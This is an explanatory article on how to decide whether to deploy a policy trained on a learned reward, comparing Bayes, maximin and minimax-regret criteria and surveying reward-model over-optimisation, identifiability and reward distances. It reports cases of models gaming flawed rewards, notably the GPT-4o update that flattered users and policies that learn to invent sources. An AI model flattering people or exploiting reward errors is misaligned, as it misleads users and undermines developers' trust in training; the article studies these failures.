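# Worst-case and average-case criteria for accepting a learned reward

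## The decision to accept a learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a function called the reward scores its behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the system to raise the score. The reward is easy to write down for a board game but not for most of what people want from a language model or a household robot, so developers estimate it from human judgements. This estimate is called a learned reward. The true reward, which nobody observes directly, is the function that would score behaviour the way the people concerned want.

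A learned reward can differ from the true reward, and training on the learned reward can push a system towards the behaviour on which they differ. Someone therefore has to decide whether to deploy the trained system. Under an average-case criterion, that person considers how well the system would do on average across all the rewards that could still be the true one. Under a worst-case criterion, they consider only the one under which the system would do worst. Statisticians and economists developed both kinds of criterion decades before anyone trained a large model on human feedback.

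### From human choices to a trained system

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip they preferred. To turn the answers into scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that treats each choice as a noisy comparison of two hidden numbers. If $r(y)$ is the score of behaviour $y$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

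$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Equal scores give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring clip 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins. Fitting the reward means adjusting the function to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, since raters sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a good hand-written reward. A year later, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed the approach as a general research direction and included among its problems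 how to establish trust in the resulting agents.

Comparisons are only one source of evidence. A person can demonstrate a task, and an algorithm can infer a reward that explains the demonstration. An engineer can also write a reward by hand, but this too is only evidence of what the engineer wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models all of these as choices from a set of options, where the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its true reward. When the options are two clips, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. For a demonstration, the options are all the courses of action the person could have shown. Nobody lists these, so the analyst has to assume the set and may get it wrong.

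Observed choices yield a posterior probability for each candidate true reward. To calculate it, one multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that candidate gives to the observed choices, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For neural networks the full calculation is usually infeasible, and developers often keep only the candidate that fits best. That is enough for training but a poor basis for deciding whether to accept the learned reward, because it discards the information about which other candidates fit nearly as well.

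The learned reward then shapes a policy, the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. For language models, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the classical objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer that policy $\pi$ gives to it, and KL measures how far the new policy has drifted from the base model. A small $\lambda$ permits a lot of drift. At the optimum, the base model's probability for each answer is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, so small errors in the reward can cause large changes in probability. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base model and the learned reward scores one 0.3 points higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would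 prefer that answer 57% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the trained policy gives it about twenty times as often as the other. If the 0.3 was an estimation error, the policy repeats that error almost every time it gives one of the two answers.

### What acceptance commits one to

Accepting a learned reward means accepting the policy that training on it produces. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the reward matters only through that policy. The policy will give answers the raters never saw to prompts they never saw, for people whom nobody consulted.

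Accepting a learned reward also settles disagreements among the raters, whether or not anyone intended it to. With unlimited comparisons and no constraints on the scores, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by how often a randomly drawn rater would prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This voting rule, known as the Borda count, tends to favour answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some love and others hate. Collecting comparisons from more raters would not show whether that is the right compromise.

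OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such decision. An update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Results from the company's standing tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway on April 24 and 25, 2025, and saw within days that the model flattered people and fuelled their anger and doubts. On April 28 it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

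Withdrawing a reward does not always undo its effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much milder fault: its models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, one reward signal had scored answers with such creatures above otherwise similar ones, and the habit spread beyond ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it had the habit too.

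### Options, states and values

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, uses decision theory's standard form for such choices, which has a set $C$ of options, a set $S$ of states, and a value $w(c,s)$ for each option in each state. A state is one complete possibility about the facts, which here mostly means one candidate for the true reward. The theory doesn't cover possibilities left out of $S$. The test results can't supply the values, which have to be assigned separately. Manski quotes the philosopher Carl Hempel, for whom rules of acceptance and rejection have no clear meaning until somebody assigns values to the possible outcomes.

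If the developer rejects the learned reward, the fallback is usually to keep the current system. Medicine has the same structure. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* considers a planner who chooses between a status quo treatment whose success rate is known and an innovation whose success rate is not.

Suppose a developer has trained a policy on a learned reward and thinks the reward could be accurate, slightly off, or badly off. The developer can deploy the new system to everyone, release it to a limited group and monitor it closely, or keep the current system. The values below are invented and measure gain or loss relative to the current system, so keeping that system scores zero in all three cases.

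| Option | Accurate | Slightly off | Badly off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | 2 | −20 |
| Limited release | 5 | 3 | −4 |
| Keep the current system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is slightly wrong, the limited release does a little better than full deployment, because fewer people encounter the fault before the developer fixes it.

Option $d$ dominates option $c$ if $w(d,s) \ge w(c,s)$ in every state and $w(d,s) > w(c,s)$ in at least one. Dominated options can be discarded, and the remaining options are called admissible. A limited release without the close watch, worth perhaps 5, 2 and −6, would be dominated by the watched release, which is worth more in two states and no less in the third. All three options in the table are admissible, since each is the best in one column.

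Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus that dominated options should be discarded, but the hard part is choosing among the rest. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations in which one rule is best in every state are "rare and uninteresting".

### Three criteria, three verdicts

The Bayes criterion needs a probability $\pi(s)$ for each state, and it selects the option with the highest average value:

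$$\max_{c \in C} \sum_{s \in S} \pi(s)\, w(c,s).$$

Suppose the developer's posterior is 0.90 that the learned reward is accurate, 0.08 that it is slightly off and 0.02 that it is badly off. Deploy then averages 9 + 0.16 − 0.40 = 8.76, Limited release averages 4.66 and Keep averages 0. The developer deploys, because the chance of a disaster lowers Deploy's average by only 0.4.

Maximin does without probabilities. It selects the option whose lowest value is highest:

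$$\max_{c \in C} \min_{s \in S} w(c,s).$$

The lowest values are −20 for Deploy, −4 for Limited release and 0 for Keep, so the developer keeps the current system.

Minimax regret also does without probabilities but compares each option with the best that was available in the same state. Regret is that shortfall, and the criterion selects the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{c \in C} \max_{s \in S} \Big[ \max_{d \in C} w(d,s) - w(c,s) \Big].$$

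The best available values are 10, 3 and 0, which gives these regrets:

| Option | Accurate | Slightly off | Badly off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Limited release | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Keep the current system | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

A developer who must pick one of the three options, without mixing them, now chooses the limited release. Keeping the current system looks safe under maximin but does rather poorly under this criterion, because forgoing a gain of 10 counts as much as losing 10.

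The Bayes verdict would be the same if the developer averaged regrets instead of values. The average regret is 0.48 for Deploy, 4.58 for Limited release and 9.24 for Keep, so the options rank in the same order as before. This is because an option's average regret is the average of the best available values minus the option's own average value, and the first term is 9.24 for every option. *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (2026) states the general result that losses and regrets lead to the same optimal Bayes rules.

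Maximin is more sensitive to where zero is set in each column. According to TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010), it is reasonable to demand that the choice should not change when every entry in one column moves by the same amount, and maximin violates this demand. Suppose an accurate learned reward would reveal that the current system does harm, perhaps by refusing requests that people rightly want met, and the developer records this as a loss of 12 instead of treating the current system as the zero point. The first column becomes −2, −7 and −12. The options' lowest values are now −20, −7 and −12, so maximin favours the limited release. The differences between the options, the regrets and the Bayes ranking have not changed. Anyone who uses maximin is therefore making a substantive assumption by valuing the fallback at zero in every state. That assumption deserves a check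 in a real case, because the current system may well have come from an imperfect learned reward of its own.

Minimax regret fails a different requirement on the same slides, that adding a new option should never switch the choice from one old option to another. None of the three criteria meets every requirement, and none does best in every state. In the example, the Bayes choice turns out best if the reward is accurate, the minimax-regret choice if it is slightly off, and the maximin choice if it is badly off. Nor can the criteria be ranked in hindsight. The GPT-4o rollback does not prove that OpenAI should have used a worst-case rule, and a smooth launch would not have proved the opposite. Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory does not place any of the three above the others, so anyone who prefers one needs to argue for it, for instance on the basis of how far the probabilities deserve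 trust or how much a forgone benefit should count.

### Three different averages

People use "average" for three different operations in this subject, and mixing them up makes test results look more informative than they are.

The familiar kind of average is taken over test cases. A developer runs the policy on a thousand prompts, scores the answers and reports the mean. The true reward, whatever it is, stays fixed throughout. The −20 in the example's table is already an average of this kind. It is the mean result over all the conversations the system would have if the reward were badly off, and many of those conversations might go well. A worst case over states is therefore different from the single worst conversation. A good mean also may not show which column is the true one. None of OpenAI's deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy, so the model could do well on them whether or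 not it flattered people.

Of the three criteria, only Bayes weights the columns and averages over the possible true rewards. The weights 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 are degrees of belief. To infer from a thousand good answers that the reward has a 90% probability of being accurate, one needs a prior and the probability of those answers in each state.

Averaging over repeated samples accounts for chance in which sample the test draws. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, proposed in 1950 to judge a rule, such as "deploy if the system passes, otherwise keep the current one", by its mean result over all the samples the test might have drawn, calculated separately in each state. If a system trained on a badly off reward would pass the test one time in ten, the rule's mean result in that state is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 0 = −2. This calculation doesn't use the probability that the reward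 is badly off. In the versions of the criteria that Manski sets out for sample data, this kind of mean replaces $w(c,s)$ and the rest of each formula is unchanged. Even a maximin evaluator therefore averages over samples, though not over true rewards.

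## What tests of a learned reward can and cannot rule out

The developer in the example wants to know which column of the table is the true one. A test helps only if its results would probably differ between columns. Some possible rewards would lead people to make exactly the same choices in every test of a given kind, so even unlimited data of that kind cannot show which of them is true. Economists call this partial identification.

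### Rewards that fit the same choices

Suppose a language model can answer a question in four ways. Raters compare the two short answers with each other and the two long answers with each other, as many times as the developer likes. Here are two candidates for the true reward:

| Answer | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Short, careful | 3 | 1 |
| Short, careless | 2 | 0 |
| Long, careful | 1 | 3 |
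| Long, careless | 0 | 2 |

Under both rewards, the careful answer scores one point higher in each tested pair, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters will prefer it 73% of the time. Even a million comparisons of these pairs would not change the prior odds between A and B. Yet a policy trained on A gives the short, careful answer, which is worth only 1 if B is true. Comparing the short careful answer with the long careful one would quickly distinguish the two rewards, since 88% of raters should prefer the short one under A and 12% under B. But a real model can produce far more kinds of answer than anyone can connect through such comparisons.

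Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of several kinds. They study systems that move from situation to situation and collect reward at each step. In such a setting one can pay a bonus for entering a room and take it back on leaving. Formally, if $s$ is the present situation, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next situation, the new reward is

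$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate at which later rewards count for less and $\Phi$ assigns any number at all to each situation. The total for every route from a given starting point changes by the same amount, so the best route stays the best. Nobody can work out $\Phi$ by watching a person choose routes. This change, called potential shaping, is harmless for training, because all the rewards that differ only in $\Phi$ rank policies identically.

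A more serious ambiguity is that demonstrations cannot distinguish between two rewards that give every action the same average value, even if the best action under each would differ in a new environment. Suppose a robot carries a tray across a wet floor and spills half the time. One reward gives 10 for a clean arrival and 0 for a spill, and another gives 5 for either. Crossing averages 5 under both, so a demonstrator who knows the odds would take a detour worth 6 under either reward. In a building with a dry floor, where the robot arrives cleanly nine times in ten, crossing is worth 9 under the first reward, which beats the detour, but still 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, a reward that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can give that action any average value there.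 The proof requires rewards that can depend on the outcome as well as the action, as in the tray example.

In theory, comparisons can do better. If people compare every possible fragment of behaviour with every other, and their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known amount of noise, unlimited data determine the reward of everything that can happen in that environment. This works only because people make mistakes. A 73 to 27 split shows how far apart two options are, whereas perfect raters would reveal only their order. For example, three answers worth 0, 1 and 10 have the same order as three worth 0, 9 and 10. Always giving the middle answer is worse on average than a coin toss between the best and the worst in the first case, but better in the second.

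All of this assumes that the model of how people choose is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard models are simple forms of noisy optimality, while real people weigh delays and risks in ways these models leave out. They also cite impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann for the obvious remedy, learning a person's goals and habits of choice from the same behaviour. An algorithm that looks for the simplest combination of the two can always end up with a degenerate one. More data of the same kind would not correct this kind of error.

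### Held-out accuracy and where training goes

In practice developers have limited data, and they usually check a learned reward by its held-out accuracy. They set some comparisons aside before fitting and count how often the learned reward gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. If $D$ is the distribution from which the test comparisons come, and $y$ is the preferred answer in each pair, this estimates

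$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,y')\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y) > r(x,y')\}\big].$$

Test accuracy is an average over $D$, so an error on a rare kind of answer hardly affects it. Suppose the base model invents a source in one answer out of a thousand, and the learned reward scores such answers one point above all the others, whose scores are nearly equal. Only about one test pair in 500 contains an invented source, so the learned reward can still be 99.8% accurate. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in the training objective, the optimal policy multiplies the relative probability of those answers by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and so invents a source in 96% of its answers.

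Training may stop well before that optimum. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified kind of policy that errors on sufficiently rare answers make almost no difference over a fixed length of training. However, the frequency below which their guarantee applies shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. A good held-out score is therefore better evidence about a lightly trained policy than about a heavily trained one.

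### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgements, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they fitted smaller learned rewards of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against these learned rewards using reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

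In both cases the stand-in for the true reward rose at first and later fell, while the learned score went on rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, they found that the true gain followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how quickly the gain grows at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly errors in the learned reward reduce it. Both depend on the learned reward's size and data, and their values differ between optimisation methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and under the formula the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The formula was first guessed from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed with $n$ up to 60,000, which is a stronger check than fitting a curve afterwards. More comparisons and larger reward models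 raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the learned rewards were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model.

A developer with a real project sees only the learned score, which gives no sign that the peak has passed. It would help to know in advance how far a given amount of data allows one to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL distance of at most $K$, the expected true gain satisfies

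$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. Optimising beyond $K \approx \log(pM)$ therefore brings no further gain and risks a loss.

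Because of the logarithm, the attainable gain grows slowly with more data. If $p$ is close to one, going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion only doubles it. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, this square-root-of-a-logarithm curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain for the smallest learned reward, compared with 57% for a straight line and 99.0% for a plain logarithm. The slow growth is therefore more certain than the exact shape of the curve. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training new policies, so it is unclear how closely the rule holds for full reinforcement learning.

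### Do benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Plotting such a curve for every candidate reward takes considerable resources, so developers often compare reward models on a shared benchmark instead. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that there was only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

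The benchmark RewardBench 2 was an attempt to improve on earlier benchmarks. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and on most of its tasks a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested 113 reward models and then used each to choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Benchmark scores correlated with task results at 0.87. When they trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models, the benchmark roughly identified the poor ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy, because they had been built from a different model than the policy, or from different prompts.

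The contrast arises at least partly because choosing the best of 16 answers can raise the probability of any kind of answer at most sixteenfold. In the earlier example, answers with invented sources could therefore rise from 0.1% of the total to no more than 1.6%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and the benchmark's average over its own test answers becomes less relevant the further the policy moves.

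Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model in place of the true reward to judge the results. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4, and was negative in some settings. Their theory suggests that this happens because accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad, while an error does no harm if the overrated answer still scores too low for the policy to shift toward it. An error can even help when a mediocre answer is common and the best one is rare. A policy trained on the true reward may then settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time, and a learned reward that underrates that answer gets the policy past it sooner. When they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that probably do no harm, the correlation usually rose, but not above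 0.4.

A more accurate judge can also train a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that judge short stories. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the policies trained by the immediate judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier checkpoint of one judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

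These rankings depend on the referee, a model that gave immediate verdicts and may favor the same stories as other immediate judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the immediate judges' policies 42 times, which is too close to half to be conclusive. The high ratings also did not reflect a fault that any reader would notice. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated policy's stories began with the same line.

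A very low benchmark score is a good reason to doubt a learned reward. A high score is weak evidence that the reward is accurate if it will be used for reinforcement learning, and better evidence if it will be used for best-of-$n$ sampling with a small $n$.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

One can compare two reward functions as wholes instead of counting errors on test pairs. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because multiplying a reward by a thousand changes its values enormously without changing how it ranks policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that ignores differences that don't affect this ranking.

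The calculation begins by removing whatever cannot affect the ranking of policies. One way is to fix any policy $\pi$, let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the total reward it expects to collect from situation $s$ onwards, and replace the reward by

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

where the average runs over the outcomes $S'$ that action $a$ may have in $s$. This cancels potential shaping. It also replaces the reward of each outcome by the average for the action, so on the wet floor the two tray rewards become identical. Next, one divides the result by its own size, which removes the scale. Finally, one measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

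For the four answers in the earlier table, with $\pi$ choosing among them at random, the first step subtracts the mean from each reward. Reward A becomes 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and reward B becomes −0.5, −1.5, 1.5, 0.5. Each has length $\sqrt{5}$. After dividing each by its length, the straight-line distance between them is 1.79, compared with 2 for exact opposites. Two rewards that agree on every tested pair can therefore be almost opposites.

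The point of the distance is its relation to loss. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R_1$, let $J_2(\pi)$ be its value under the learned reward $R_2$, and let $W$ be the largest true loss that can result from a change of policy to which the learned reward does not object:

$$W = \max_{\pi_1,\pi_2}\,\{\,J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) : J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)\,\}.$$

For every STARC distance $d$ there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

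$$L \cdot d(R_1,R_2) \;\le\; \frac{W}{\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)} \;\le\; U \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

The denominator is the full range of value that policies can achieve under the true reward. The upper bound guarantees that a small distance leads to only a small loss, whatever the training algorithm does, and the lower bound guarantees that when the distance is large, some change of policy would cause a substantial loss. If A is the true reward and B the learned one, moving from the short, careful answer to the long, careless one raises the learned score from 1 to 2 and cuts the true value from 3 to 0, which is the whole range. The bounds describe what could happen but don't predict the result of a given training run. Their constants also vary with the environment and the version of the distance, so a distance of 0.1 does not mean a loss of 10%.

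EPIC, an earlier distance that Adam Gleave and others proposed in 2020, also removes potential shaping and then uses the correlation between the two rewards. It also has an upper bound on loss, but the bound scales with the size of the numbers in the true reward. Those numbers can be huge even when policies differ little in total reward, for instance if large bonuses and penalties cancel out along every route. The bound then permits the largest possible loss. EPIC has no lower bound, because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation with actual loss of 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance.

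STARC, unlike EPIC, depends on how the environment behaves. The two tray rewards have a STARC distance of zero on the wet floor and a positive one on the dry floor, so an evaluator has to use the environment in which the system will work. In large environments the distance also has to be estimated from samples, which can inflate it considerably. In a simulated robot-arm task, two rewards with a true distance of zero were estimated to be 0.90 apart, and a reward and its exact opposite 1.71 apart.

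A bigger obstacle to using the formula to accept or reject a learned reward is that it also requires the true reward. An experimenter running a simulation writes the true reward, but nobody has it in a real project, and a developer who did would train on it directly. The developer can instead compute the distance from the learned reward to each candidate reward that still fits the evidence. If all of these distances are small, the remaining ambiguity hardly matters. If one is large, the developer can focus the next round of comparisons on that candidate.

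### The scale problem

STARC ignores the scale of a reward, which is right for comparing rankings. The criteria for choosing between Deploy, Limited release and Keep do not ignore it. Multiply every value in the "accurate" column of the developer's table by 5, so that the options are worth 50, 25 and 0 there. Within that column nothing of substance has changed, as the options keep their order and their relative distances. The regrets are now:

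| Option | Accurate | Slightly off | Badly off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Limited release | 25 | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Keep the current system | 50 | 3 | 0 | 50 |

Minimax regret chose the limited release before and chooses full deployment now.

Averages across possible rewards have the same weakness. Multiplying the "badly off" column by 20 and leaving the "accurate" column unchanged lowers Deploy's average from 8.76 to 1.16 and Limited release's from 4.66 to 3.14, so the Bayes criterion switches to Limited release. Multiplying a column by 20 affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying its probability by 20, so the influence of a 0.02 probability on the verdict is undefined until someone fixes the scale. Rescaling doesn't change maximin's choice in this table, because Keep is worth zero in every column and the other two options are negative in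 one. But this depends on the choice of zero point, which is separately open to question.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to people's choices puts reward scores on a scale where a one-point lead always means a 73% preference. This scale measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If 99% of raters prefer correct spelling to a typing error, the fitted gap is 4.6 points. If only 60% can tell which of two pieces of financial advice would ruin the customer, the gap is 0.4. Comparing scores across candidate rewards on this scale assumes that raters are equally noisy under each of them. The choices can't be used to check this assumption, because halving all the scores and halving the noise predicts exactly the same choices.

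Another approach is to divide each reward by its range, as in the STARC bounds. This assumes that the stakes are equal whichever reward is true. For the three options in the original table, the largest regrets become 1 for Deploy, 0.5 for Limited release and 1 for Keep, and rescaling a column no longer changes them. However, the "slightly off" column, where at most 3 points were at stake, now counts as much as the disaster. The result also depends on options that nobody would take. Suppose we add a release without any safety filters, worth 9, 0 and −100. It is worse than Deploy in every column, but it increases the range of the last column from 20 to 100. Deploy's regret in that column falls to 0.2, its largest regret falls to one third, and minimax regret now selects Deploy. STARC takes the range over all possible policies, so the range doesn't depend on which options are listed, but it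 does depend on the worst possible behaviour.

Gao and colleagues shifted each learned reward so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled their stand-in for the true reward to a variance of one. This made their curves comparable, as they intended. Using the same scaling to weigh candidate rewards against each other would assume that the ordinary spread among a model's answers matters equally under all of them. Rare catastrophes can also affect the range far more than the variance. Suppose a reward has a variance of 1 and a range of 10, and one answer in a million is then found to lie 100 points below the previous worst. The variance grows by about 1% and the range elevenfold. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the catastrophe at nearly its full size, while dividing by the range shrinks all the everyday differences to a tenth or less.

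The remaining option is to value the outcomes in every column in the same unit from outside the rewards, such as money or injuries, as the original table does implicitly. Somebody then has to judge how much help in one state makes up for a given harm in another, but a rough answer may be enough. In that table, Limited release remains the minimax-regret choice as long as the multiplier on the "accurate" column is between 0.4 and 4.

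## Averaging over possible rewards

Once the values in the developer's table share a unit, the Bayes criterion needs only a probability for each column. Of the two main arguments for averaging with these probabilities, one starts from rules for consistent preferences and the other from the near-consensus that nobody should choose a dominated option.

### Savage's axioms

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage argued for averaging without assuming any probabilities at the start. *Descriptive Decision Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2017) sets out his framework, in which an option is a list of outcomes, one for each state. A person must be able to rank any two options, and the rankings must not be circular. If they would rather win a prize when event A happens than when event B happens, they should also prefer A for any other prize. Replacing an outcome with a better one should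 improve an option. Two more axioms are technical. The remaining axiom, the sure-thing principle, contributes most to the argument. It requires that when two options have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them not depend on what that outcome is.

Maximin violates this principle because its ranking of two options can depend on a state in which they have the same value. Suppose a quick rollback limits the damage of full deployment, so that Deploy is worth 10, 2 and −4 in the three states, while Limited release is worth 5, 3 and −4 as before. Maximin ranks them equally, since the lowest value of each is −4. If both were worth 10 in the last state instead, the lowest value would be 2 for Deploy and 3 for Limited release, so maximin would prefer Limited release.

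Savage proved that anyone who obeys all six axioms ranks options as if by their average utility, using a single set of probabilities for the states. The proof doesn't show that people should obey the axioms, and many don't. One example uses a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. Under the first option, every ticket pays \$1 million. Under the second, ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 11 pay \$5 million and the rest pay \$1 million. Many people take the certain million. If tickets 12 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the chance of \$5 million. This switch violates the sure-thing principle, because the only change is in a part that both options share. The economist Maurice Allais described this pattern in 1953, and 17 of 29 subjects showed it in a 1974 experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's theory is no longer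 considered an accurate description of how people choose, but it still has wide support as a standard for how they should. A developer who values a guarantee against harm for its own sake can reject the sure-thing principle, and the theorem then doesn't apply to them.

The axioms don't determine which probabilities a developer should use. Two people can obey every axiom even if one gives "badly off" a probability of 0.02 and the other gives it 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that the probabilities in the theorem need not even match what a person believes, since their preferences could satisfy the axioms and have little to do with their beliefs.

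The theorem also assumes that the scale problem has been solved. According to *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023), Savage used that name for an informal idea behind two formal postulates. One is the rule about shared outcomes. The other is state-independence, which roughly requires that if one outcome is better than another in one state, it is better in every state. When the states are candidate rewards, this fails for outcomes such as "the user gets a short answer", which may be good under one reward and bad under another. The outcomes therefore have to be amounts of true value, and comparing those amounts across rewards requires a common unit, which human choices alone can't supply.

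### The complete class theorem

A similar conclusion follows from the rule against dominated options, by Wald's complete class theorem. The simplest form of the theorem assumes finitely many states and options, and lets the evaluator choose between options at random. Every admissible choice is then a Bayes choice under some prior.

With two states one can draw the proof. Plot each option as a point, with its value in one state along the horizontal axis and its value in the other along the vertical. Picking by lot fills in the straight lines between the points, so the available choices form a shape without dents. The admissible choices lie on its upper right edge. At any point on that edge one can lay a straight line that touches the shape and has all of it on one side, and the slope of the line gives the ratio of the two probabilities. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*,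 prove the version for any finite number of states. For an admissible choice $c^*$ there are weights $\pi(s) \ge 0$ that sum to one, such that

$$\sum_{s} \pi(s)\,w(c^*,s) \;\ge\; \sum_{s} \pi(s)\,w(c,s) \quad\text{for every available } c.$$

Whether an evaluator can choose by lot affects which actions are worth taking. Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) considers three actions in two states, worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither of the other actions dominates the first, and a maximin evaluator who could not randomize would choose it. But a coin toss between the other two is worth 5.5 on average in both states, and no prior makes the first action the best. Demski prefers this argument for Bayesian decision theory to the better-known ones about bets because it shows that the person has a better option in the decision they actually face. The arguments about bets show only that an inconsistent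 person would lose money in hypothetical games.

Polson and Zantedeschi also give an example with data. Suppose a system has passed ten tests and someone must forecast the probability that it fails the next one. Using the observed failure rate gives a forecast of zero. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, so the penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite if the system then fails. Ten passes followed by a failure can occur at any true failure rate strictly between zero and one, so the average penalty is infinite at all of those rates. Adding half a failure and half a success to the record gives a forecast of about 4.5%, and this rule, which is Bayes under a particular prior, has a lower average penalty at every one of those rates.

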